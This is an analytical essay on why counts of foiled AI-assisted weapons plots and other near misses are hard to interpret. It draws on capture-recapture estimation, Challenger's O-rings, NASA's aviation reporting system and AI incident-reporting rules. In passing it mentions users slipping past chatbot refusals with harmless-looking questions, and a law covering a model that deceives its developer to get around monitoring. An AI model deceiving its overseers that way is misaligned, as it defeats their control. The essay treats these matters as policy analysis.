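The most direct way to measure detection is to stage attempts and count how many are reported. An agency could have 40 testers try to buy a controlled material under false pretences. If suppliers report 12 of them, the detection rate for such purchases is about 30 per cent, and 60 genuine reports would imply about 200 genuine attempts. But with only 40 tests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 16 to 44 per cent, which would put the number of attempts between about 135 and 380. The result also applies only to buyers who behave like the testers.

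### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If 30 per cent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30 per cent of the lake. Analysts can do the same with two lists of people or events. If the lists hold n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases are on both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

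Suppose the police know of 60 plots, an AI developer knows of 40, and 12 plots are on both lists. The police found 12 of the developer's 40, or 30 per cent. If they also found 30 per cent of all plots, there were 60 / 0.30 = 200 plots in total. The two lists together contain 88 plots, so 112 would be on neither.

The simple version of the method makes four assumptions:

- The population is closed, so the same plots were there for both lists to find.
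- Analysts can tell when two records refer to the same plot.
- Being on one list makes a plot neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
- Every plot has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

The assumptions behind capture-recapture estimates hold better for fish than for plotters. Matching records is hard when one list has an email address and the other a name. The developer's list and the police list also affect each other. If the developer tells the police about eight plots they would have missed, the police list grows from 60 to 68 and the overlap from 12 to 20, so the estimate drops from 200 to 136 although the number of plots is the same. If the police arrest people before they ever open a chatbot, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

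Hiding distorts the estimate most, because someone who avoids detection by one source usually avoids the other as well. Suppose that 100 of the 200 plotters are careless and 100 are careful, and that each source finds half of the careless ones but only 2 per cent of the careful ones. Each list then has 52 names, about 25 of them on both, and the estimate is 52 × 52/25, or about 108. In effect, the estimate leaves out nearly all the careful plotters, who are also likely to be the more competent.

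With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. The estimate still omits plotters who have no chance of appearing on any list, so for catastrophic misuse it is best treated as a minimum, and only if being on one list doesn't make a plotter less likely to be on another.

### Reasons not to report

An incident is counted only if someone notices it and is willing to record it. For instance, US states with low construction injury rates tended to have high death rates, probably in part because employers under-reported injuries. An employer can leave a sprained back out of the log much more easily than they can conceal a death. A falling injury rate may therefore show only that workers are reporting fewer of their injuries, particularly if their bonuses depend on a low rate.

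Near misses are even easier to leave out, since nobody was hurt. At NASA, people catalogued near misses better when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects, according to research by Peter Madsen described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003, launched in a period of low reporting, though one accident can't show that low reporting leads to disasters. If better leadership produces more reports, a rising count of near misses can be a sign that an organisation is getting safer.

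AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will get worse headlines than one that doesn't look. As far as Anthropic knew, no other AI company had published anything like its biology cases, but that is little evidence that other companies' customers behave better.

### When the count becomes a target

People judged by a number can often change it without changing what it was supposed to measure. A police unit whose budget depends on foiled plots has a reason to run more stings and to call a boastful conversation a plot. A developer that promises to halve dangerous conversations could define "dangerous" more narrowly. The first practice inflates the count and the second deflates it, so one has to know who benefits from a higher or lower count before guessing the direction of the error.

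Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA's list of unsolved problems included damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. In December 1985, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked NASA to close the O-ring entries although they were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell of Thiokol told the presidential commission on the accident that he had proposed closing them because he was asked to. He said NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more.

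On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger launched, an entry in the tracking system recorded the O-ring problem as closed. The count of open problems fell, although the seals had not changed. Two NASA managers testified that the entry was a mistake and that they had rejected Thiokol's request to close the problem. Because of the entry, nobody raised the O-rings as an open launch constraint in the review before the flight.

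### Databases built from news reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why totals from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on journalists, can't measure risk by themselves. A rise could mean that AI systems cause harm in a larger share of uses, that people use them more, or that journalists report more of the harm. To separate these explanations, an analyst needs figures on use and reporting rates, which the database doesn't have.

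Researchers can check the database's count for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded up to four incidents a month, and the state up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was 0.123, so one count explains only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

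They also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

Some of the mismatch may come from differences in coverage, since the database includes a few incidents outside California and some involving Teslas that a human was supervising. Even so, press reports would have been almost useless for tracking how often collisions happened.

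Abraham and colleagues are more optimistic about experts who read the individual reports. From those reports, they could identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded their fleets in California and when Cruise withdrew. This was a fairly easy test because they already knew the industry's history.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer, but they do show why a count is hard to interpret without mileage.

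For catastrophic misuse, both the rate and the total matter. If a chatbot's users double and the plotters among them double too, the developer could correctly say that the share of plotters hasn't changed, but twice as many people might carry out an attack.

Late reporting can make a count appear to fall when nothing has changed. The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, so the latest six months will tend to be undercounted. MIT, whose tracker sorts the database's incidents by type and severity, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that trends are only indicative.

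News coverage can also lead to more news coverage. In 2026 the database's blog called fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The story was about the database, which is itself compiled from news reports.

### Users who move elsewhere

Safeguards can make a count a less reliable measure of the danger it is supposed to track. Suppose 100 people are planning attacks, and 60 of them use a chatbot whose developer detects half of them, or 30. The developer then blocks suspicious users more aggressively, and 40 of the 60 move to a model they run on their own computers. The developer still detects half of the 20 who remain, so its count falls from 30 to 10.

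The number of recorded plotters has fallen by two thirds, from 30 to 10, but there are still 100 plotters, so the number undetected has risen from 70 to 90. The record would look the same if 40 of them had given up violence. Similarly, suppressing heart patients' extra beats looked successful until investigators counted the deaths.

Blocking might still help, because the model that plotters switch to may be less capable and some people will give up if they have to install anything. But the developer can't tell from its own logs how often either happens. Better evidence would come from following some of the banned users, from other services that notice the same people arriving, or from asking what arrested plotters had used.

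Abraham and colleagues found a pattern in deepfake incidents consistent with displacement. Their adjusted measure of risk fell sharply after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020. Later international declarations and laws had no clear effect or coincided with an increase. They suggest that rules work when they apply to a platform everyone has to use, and fail when anonymous users already have copies of the software. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The database contained hardly any deepfake incidents from 2020, and the study measured use of the software by how many programmers had bookmarked it on GitHub. The study did not track whether users moved from one tool to another.

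### How people react to near misses

Even an accurate count does not show whether a near miss is good or bad news. If a plot gets within a day of success and then collapses, one could conclude that the danger is greater than anyone thought, or that the defences work.

People often find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager with the near miss similarly to the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. If luck is all that separates a near miss from a failure, the manager with the near miss and the one who failed should have received similar ratings.

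The next experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everybody the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Students playing a simulation made daily operating decisions. They had been told the payoffs in advance and could consult estimates of damage to a vehicle's wheels. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

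Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were sensibly revising the odds of failure after seeing things turn out well. They found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. A lower estimate might have been a reasonable inference, but taking more risk at the same odds needs some other justification.

Later research found the same tendency with natural hazards. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that risk professionals and the general public both took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) examines hurricane threats to a house and a cruise, and a storm threat to an oil rig. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*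 (2015) quotes their conclusion that people "illegitimately underestimate the danger" when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

How people react to a near miss depends on how they see it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people remember as an escape, from a "vulnerable" one, which they remember as a disaster that almost happened. A hurricane that weakens just before landfall could be either. People who focus on the harm it nearly did are more likely to prepare for the next storm than people who focus on their escape.

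Experiments show that a near miss can make people complacent, but not how often it does when their own lives are at stake. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* says the research is "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, which seems too strong. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation was only a minor factor in their decisions.

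### The O-rings before Challenger

NASA kept unusually good records of its near misses. It recovered the shuttle's boosters after almost every flight, and engineers took them apart and inspected the seals. The detection rate was therefore high and fairly steady, so an increase in recorded damage meant that actual damage had increased.

Part of the increase had a known cause, the leak check done before each flight. Technicians pumped gas into the joints, and this could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the O-rings. As they raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew that the check could contribute to the damage, but kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal more reliably.

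Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, the Commission found, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095, a margin of about 5 per cent. On a flight in April 1985, the main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring lost 0.032 inches but held.

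NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal launch constraint because of this flight, then waived it for every flight that followed. He argued that a more thorough leak check would ensure that the main seal worked. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote that July that the same failure in one of the joints between booster segments could kill people, because the backup seal there might not close the gap in time.

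On the night before Challenger's launch, managers also looked at whether cold weather made the damage worse. They compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
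| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission already knew what it was looking for. Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

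The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, attacked the reasoning behind these decisions. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded one ring by only a third of its radius, and a ring failed in tests only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred." He compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the remaining two thirds are not a safety factor.

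### When a near miss is evidence of safety

Near misses are sometimes good grounds for reassurance. A barrier that holds has passed a test, and someone who ignored every success would overestimate the danger. If a hospital's backup generator has started in all 200 power failures, the hospital has good reason to trust it, because the generator was built for power failures and the next failure will probably resemble the last 200.

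Feynman compared flying the shuttle to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Extending his comparison shows how a near miss can raise or lower the estimated risk. Suppose there is an even chance that a six-chamber revolver holds one bullet or none. The risk from pulling the trigger is 1 in 12, or 8.3 per cent. If the gun clicks harmlessly, it is a little more likely to be empty, and after another spin the risk is 7.6 per cent. But if somebody opens the cylinder and finds a bullet, which is closer to what happened with the O-ring damage, the risk is 16.7 per cent, even though nobody has been hurt.

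A near miss is evidence of safety when the barrier was meant to handle that kind of event, people understand why it held, and the next test will be no harder. If the event wasn't supposed to happen, or the outcome depended on luck, the near miss is evidence of danger. NASA should have been alarmed on both counts, because the seals weren't supposed to meet hot gas and the damage varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood.

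Even a genuine run of successes must be long to support much confidence that the risk is low. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the true risk were 12 per cent a flight, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty. Feynman reports that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a figure the flight record could not have justified.

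A foiled plot can support both readings at once. Suppose an analyst expects two serious plots a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of getting past the police, which gives an expected 0.2 attacks a year. She then learns from a new investigation that there are six plots a year, each with a 5 per cent chance. Each plot is half as likely to get past the police as she thought, but she should now expect 0.3 attacks a year because there are three times as many plots.

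How a plot came to light is usually the best guide to which reading deserves more weight. If an informant was in the group from the start, the case is some evidence that police can stop groups that recruit strangers. If officers found the materials while searching a home over an unrelated extortion case, as happened with the man who had items for extracting ricin, the case is evidence that the ordinary defences had missed a plotter. Neither kind of case can show what share of plots the police stop, because both include only plots that were stopped. An analyst who studies only foiled plots makes much the same mistake as the managers who left out the undamaged flights.

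## What near-miss reporting can teach without a rate

A foiled plot can show that a barrier is weak even if nobody knows how many other plots there were. US aviation has collected such lessons since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), although the agency that funds it warns against using the reports to estimate how often events occur.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

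On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

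The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could punish them. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to run it. Anyone can report an unsafe event or condition. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, 53 per cent of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Most of the rest came from private pilots and flight attendants, with a few hundred each from controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

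Each form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people or companies involved, and NASA later destroys the original report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed the system, distinguishes two kinds of legal protection. "Use immunity" prevents the FAA from using a report as evidence against the people involved. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if the violation was inadvertent, he reported it within ten days and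 he had committed no other in the previous five years. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal a lack of competence. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably work without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and combine reports of the same event. They choose some reports for full analysis and may phone the reporter with questions. They record what contributed to the incident and what Reynard calls "recovery" factors, the reasons it did not become an accident. If a hazard needs attention, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport, but they can't order anyone to act. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

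These numbers don't measure how dangerous flying is. The system received about 400 reports a month when it began and now generally receives more than 10,000, but that doesn't mean flying has become 25 times as dangerous. Many people never report what they see, NASA doesn't verify most of what it receives, and some reporters write mainly to protect themselves from a penalty. The FAA therefore warns that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", though it considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

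NASA also tried surveying pilots to track safety incidents. In 2009 the National Research Council advised against using the survey to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). Aviation has willing witnesses and a well-funded regulator, so anyone trying to measure the rate of plots is unlikely to do better.

### Whether it made flying safer

There is good evidence that the reports lead to repairs. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for part of the taxiway. The FAA arranged a correction after another alert, about pilots' and controllers' charts that gave different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to land. One report was enough in each case, because anybody could confirm the problem by looking at the pavement or the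 charts.

NASA also credits the system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

It is much harder to establish whether these changes prevented accidents. Reynard writes that "it is impossible to document a non-event", although he thinks it reasonable to say that the system has saved lives. NASA says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. The system's effect would be difficult to isolate because flying has become safer for many reasons, and the system is one of 185 information sources that the FAA and the aviation industry use to monitor risk.

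An example from medicine shows how easily people can go back to inferring a rate from voluntary reports. According to APSF, an anaesthesia safety foundation, such reports of a complication during a bile-duct procedure led doctors to change how they perform it. The foundation admits that the reports can't fully determine how common the complication is, but it has received few in ten years and believes, for that reason, that the complication may have become rarer. That is possible, but doctors may also have stopped reporting a complication everybody now knows about. The change in practice is much better evidence that the reports were useful.

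The system has also proved hard to copy. NASA runs a similar one for railways, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some left because they considered it ineffective. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting depends on people believing that somebody will respond.

### The relief valve at Davis-Besse

A lesson is useful only if it reaches the people who could make the same mistake. On 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor's cooling system. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. As the system lost water, steam formed in it and pushed water up into the pressuriser, a connected tank. The operators saw the tank's gauge rising, concluded that the system had plenty of water, and stopped the pumps. After about 20 minutes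 they realised that the valve was open and closed another valve on the same line. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and its core was unharmed.

On 28 March 1979, the corresponding valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but had been running at nearly full power. The operators saw the same misleading rise in the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to close a second valve that stopped the leak, and part of the core melted.

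The presidential commission on the accident described a warning from inside the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Thirteen months before the accident, Bert Dunn, a senior engineer there, wrote in a memo that the operators at Davis-Besse had been lucky and that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions about when to leave the pumps running. Colleagues who dealt with customers worried that following his advice might overfill the cooling system. Nobody settled the question before the accident, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received the instructions.

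Dunn needed to know what had misled the operators, why the core had survived and which other plants had the same design. He could learn the first two from a single event and the third from the company's customer list, so he did not need to know how often relief valves stick.

(It is easier to pick out the right memo after an accident. A large manufacturer presumably receives many warnings, and most of them never come true. But it would have cost little to answer the question about overfilling, compared with what a mistake could cost.)

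### When the cause is an adversary

A pilot who nearly hits a mountain wants to avoid it next time, so he has a reason to tell others what went wrong. The planner of a failed attack usually knows the most about it, but he has every reason to lie or say nothing. If nobody caught him, he won't report that his first attempt failed.

ASRS doesn't address this problem. NASA asks people not to send it reports of crimes such as hijackings and bomb threats, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the reporter's name. Promising plotters confidentiality and immunity in exchange for information would make no sense.

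But people other than the plotter also make mistakes. A supplier's clerk may approve an order and later realise that the customer lied, a police officer may dismiss a tip that turns out to be true, and a reviewer at an AI company may wrongly clear a suspicious account. They want to prevent attacks, much as pilots want to avoid crashes, but may stay quiet for fear of losing their jobs. It would make sense to offer them protection for honest mistakes.

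Publication is also riskier than in aviation, where warning pilots about a mountain doesn't make it more dangerous. Plotters who learn which supplier doesn't check its customers can place their orders there. The people running a misuse reporting scheme would have to warn defenders privately and publish only after somebody had fixed the weakness, if at all.

Reports about plots also describe suspects, some of whom are innocent. Removing a suspect's name may not protect them if newspapers covered the arrest, and publishing the details could prejudice a trial. Investigators may therefore keep a case secret for years, while other suppliers repeat the mistake made in that case.

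### Who could report instead

AI developers, suppliers and the police each see a different part of a plot, and each has reasons to hold something back.

| Who reports | What they can see | What they might withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | The user's requests, the model's answers and which safeguards failed | Answers the model should have refused, for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, and details that would help rivals |
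| Suppliers | Orders, payments, delivery addresses and earlier refusals | Orders they filled by mistake, and customers' commercial secrets |
| Police | Seized materials, interviews and accomplices | Informants, surveillance methods, evidence for a trial and tips that officers ignored |

All three might leave out their own mistakes, which are often the most useful part. Companies have done this when the law allowed it. Wei and Heim describe US states that required companies to report data breaches unless the data were encrypted. Some companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole.

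A neutral body that cannot punish anyone, like NASA in aviation, might get franker reports. Wei and Heim doubt that this would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

### What AI rules require

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended systems for reporting harm from AI, on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. But the main definitions and laws mostly cover events that have already caused harm, so they leave out most near misses.

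Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident must lead directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A foiled plot that hurt nobody would at most be a hazard. (The OECD's own monitor does not always apply this distinction, as its entry on ChatGPT's answers about weapons showed.)

The European Union's AI Act also requires harm before an incident must be reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Act's deadlines for reporting a "serious incident" as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. A separate EU code of practice calls for developers who sign it to report incidents as part of managing systemic risks, including those from CBRN weapons.

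California's law, SB 53, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that causes death or injury
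- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anybody is hurt, and it concerns the model's behaviour, not the user's. If a chatbot helped somebody plan a biological attack and the police stopped him in time, the developer would apparently have no duty to report it under this definition. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

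The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026.

### Escalating before harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes passing some cases to international authorities before anyone has confirmed harm. A case would go to them immediately if an AI system assisted with a CBRN weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or a developer lost control of a model. The paper compares this with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

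The proposal justifies early escalation by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless somebody acts, and nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The last condition clearly fits AI developers, who rarely learn what a user does after a conversation. It is harder to establish that severe harm is likely. A smallpox case endangers other people whatever the patient intends, whereas an answer about a weapon endangers them only if the recipient wants to use it and can overcome the remaining barriers. For most of the people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, severe harm was probably unlikely. The proposal therefore needs some test of whether a threat is credible, such as evidence that the user has relevant training or is trying to get materials.

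Gomez and colleagues tried their scheme on ten incidents and variations of them. They put an alleged ricin plot, which they label a CBRN near miss, in the "discard" category, meaning that it needed no international response. They also discarded a case in which somebody failed to pass on a credible warning about public safety. They first check whether AI was a cause and discard cases in which it was not, which is reasonable for deciding when to call on AI authorities. But a plot that involved no AI could still reveal a weak barrier that a plotter with a chatbot would also face, so a system for learning from near misses should keep such cases.

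Critics can object that early reporting would produce too many false alarms, since nearly everyone a weapons filter flags is likely to be innocent, as the earlier example of ten plotters among a million users showed. Gomez and colleagues' trigger would avoid some of these false alarms because it requires the model to have given assistance, so refused questions would not count. The harm from the rest depends on how the reports are handled. Comparing a name with reports of suspicious purchases is much less disruptive than sending armed police to someone's home.

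Privacy is a harder objection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that monitoring can require companies to log users' data, and that users can sometimes be identified even after the company removes their names. As a partial answer suggested by ASRS, a developer could report imminent threats to the police with the user's name and send everything else to a learning system without it. Removing names works less well for plots than for flights, because there are far fewer plots and the details of one may identify the suspect.

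A reporting system can also receive more reports than it can process. InvestigateWest quotes an ASRS director who said that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but could fully process only 20 per cent, and that funding had not increased since 1997. Grouping incidents by root cause, as Gomez and colleagues propose, would help, because hundreds of similar answers from one model might become a single case. Relying entirely on automated alerts would be a poor way to save time, because people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

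### A model record for a foiled attempt

A useful record of a foiled attempt would explain what went wrong, what prevented a disaster and what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, as Dunn did for Davis-Besse.

In an invented case, a man plans to poison people at a festival. A chatbot refuses his open requests for help but answers several questions that look harmless. He orders a restricted material in the name of a company he registered for the purpose. One supplier refuses the order but tells nobody. Another confirms that the company exists and approves the order. Before it ships, a clerk who lives near the delivery address recognises the address as a row of storage units and calls the police.

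| Question | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What stage did he reach? | Acquisition. A supplier had approved his order but had not shipped it. |
| Which barriers did he pass? | Some of the chatbot's safeguards and the second supplier's check on the company. The first supplier's refusal only delayed him. |
| What stopped him? | A clerk recognised the address and called the police. |
| Was that luck? | Mostly. The supplier had no rule about checking addresses, and the clerk knew this one only because she lived nearby. |
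| Which change would have let him continue? | A different clerk on duty. He would then have had the material, but he would still have needed to turn it into a weapon and use it without anyone stopping him. |
| How good is the evidence? | Order records and the clerk's statement are reliable. The police believe that he lacked the skill to make a weapon, but nobody has tested this. |
| Who needs to know? | Other suppliers of the material, and the chatbot's developer. |

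Whether luck stopped an attempt depends on whether the barrier would probably have worked again. If the supplier had trained all its staff to check addresses, the clerk's call would have been evidence of a working safeguard, even if she was the only person who noticed. It had not, so the same order would probably have gone through on another day.

Asking which change would have let him continue also guards against exaggeration. With a different clerk, he would have obtained the material, but at least two difficult steps would have remained, so this was a precursor and not a near miss in the strict sense. An analyst could try to calculate his chance of completing those steps, as the NRC does for reactors, but the suppliers don't need that number to improve their checks.

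The first supplier did not warn the others, and the same failure preceded the crash of Flight 514. A private warning might have stopped the order without relying on luck. Suppliers could be warned to confirm delivery addresses and look out for this customer without being told how he had got past the second supplier.

A regulator could then place test orders with other suppliers, using a newly registered company and a storage unit. If most suppliers approved the orders, the weakness would be common and worth fixing, even though nobody would know how many plotters had tried to exploit it.
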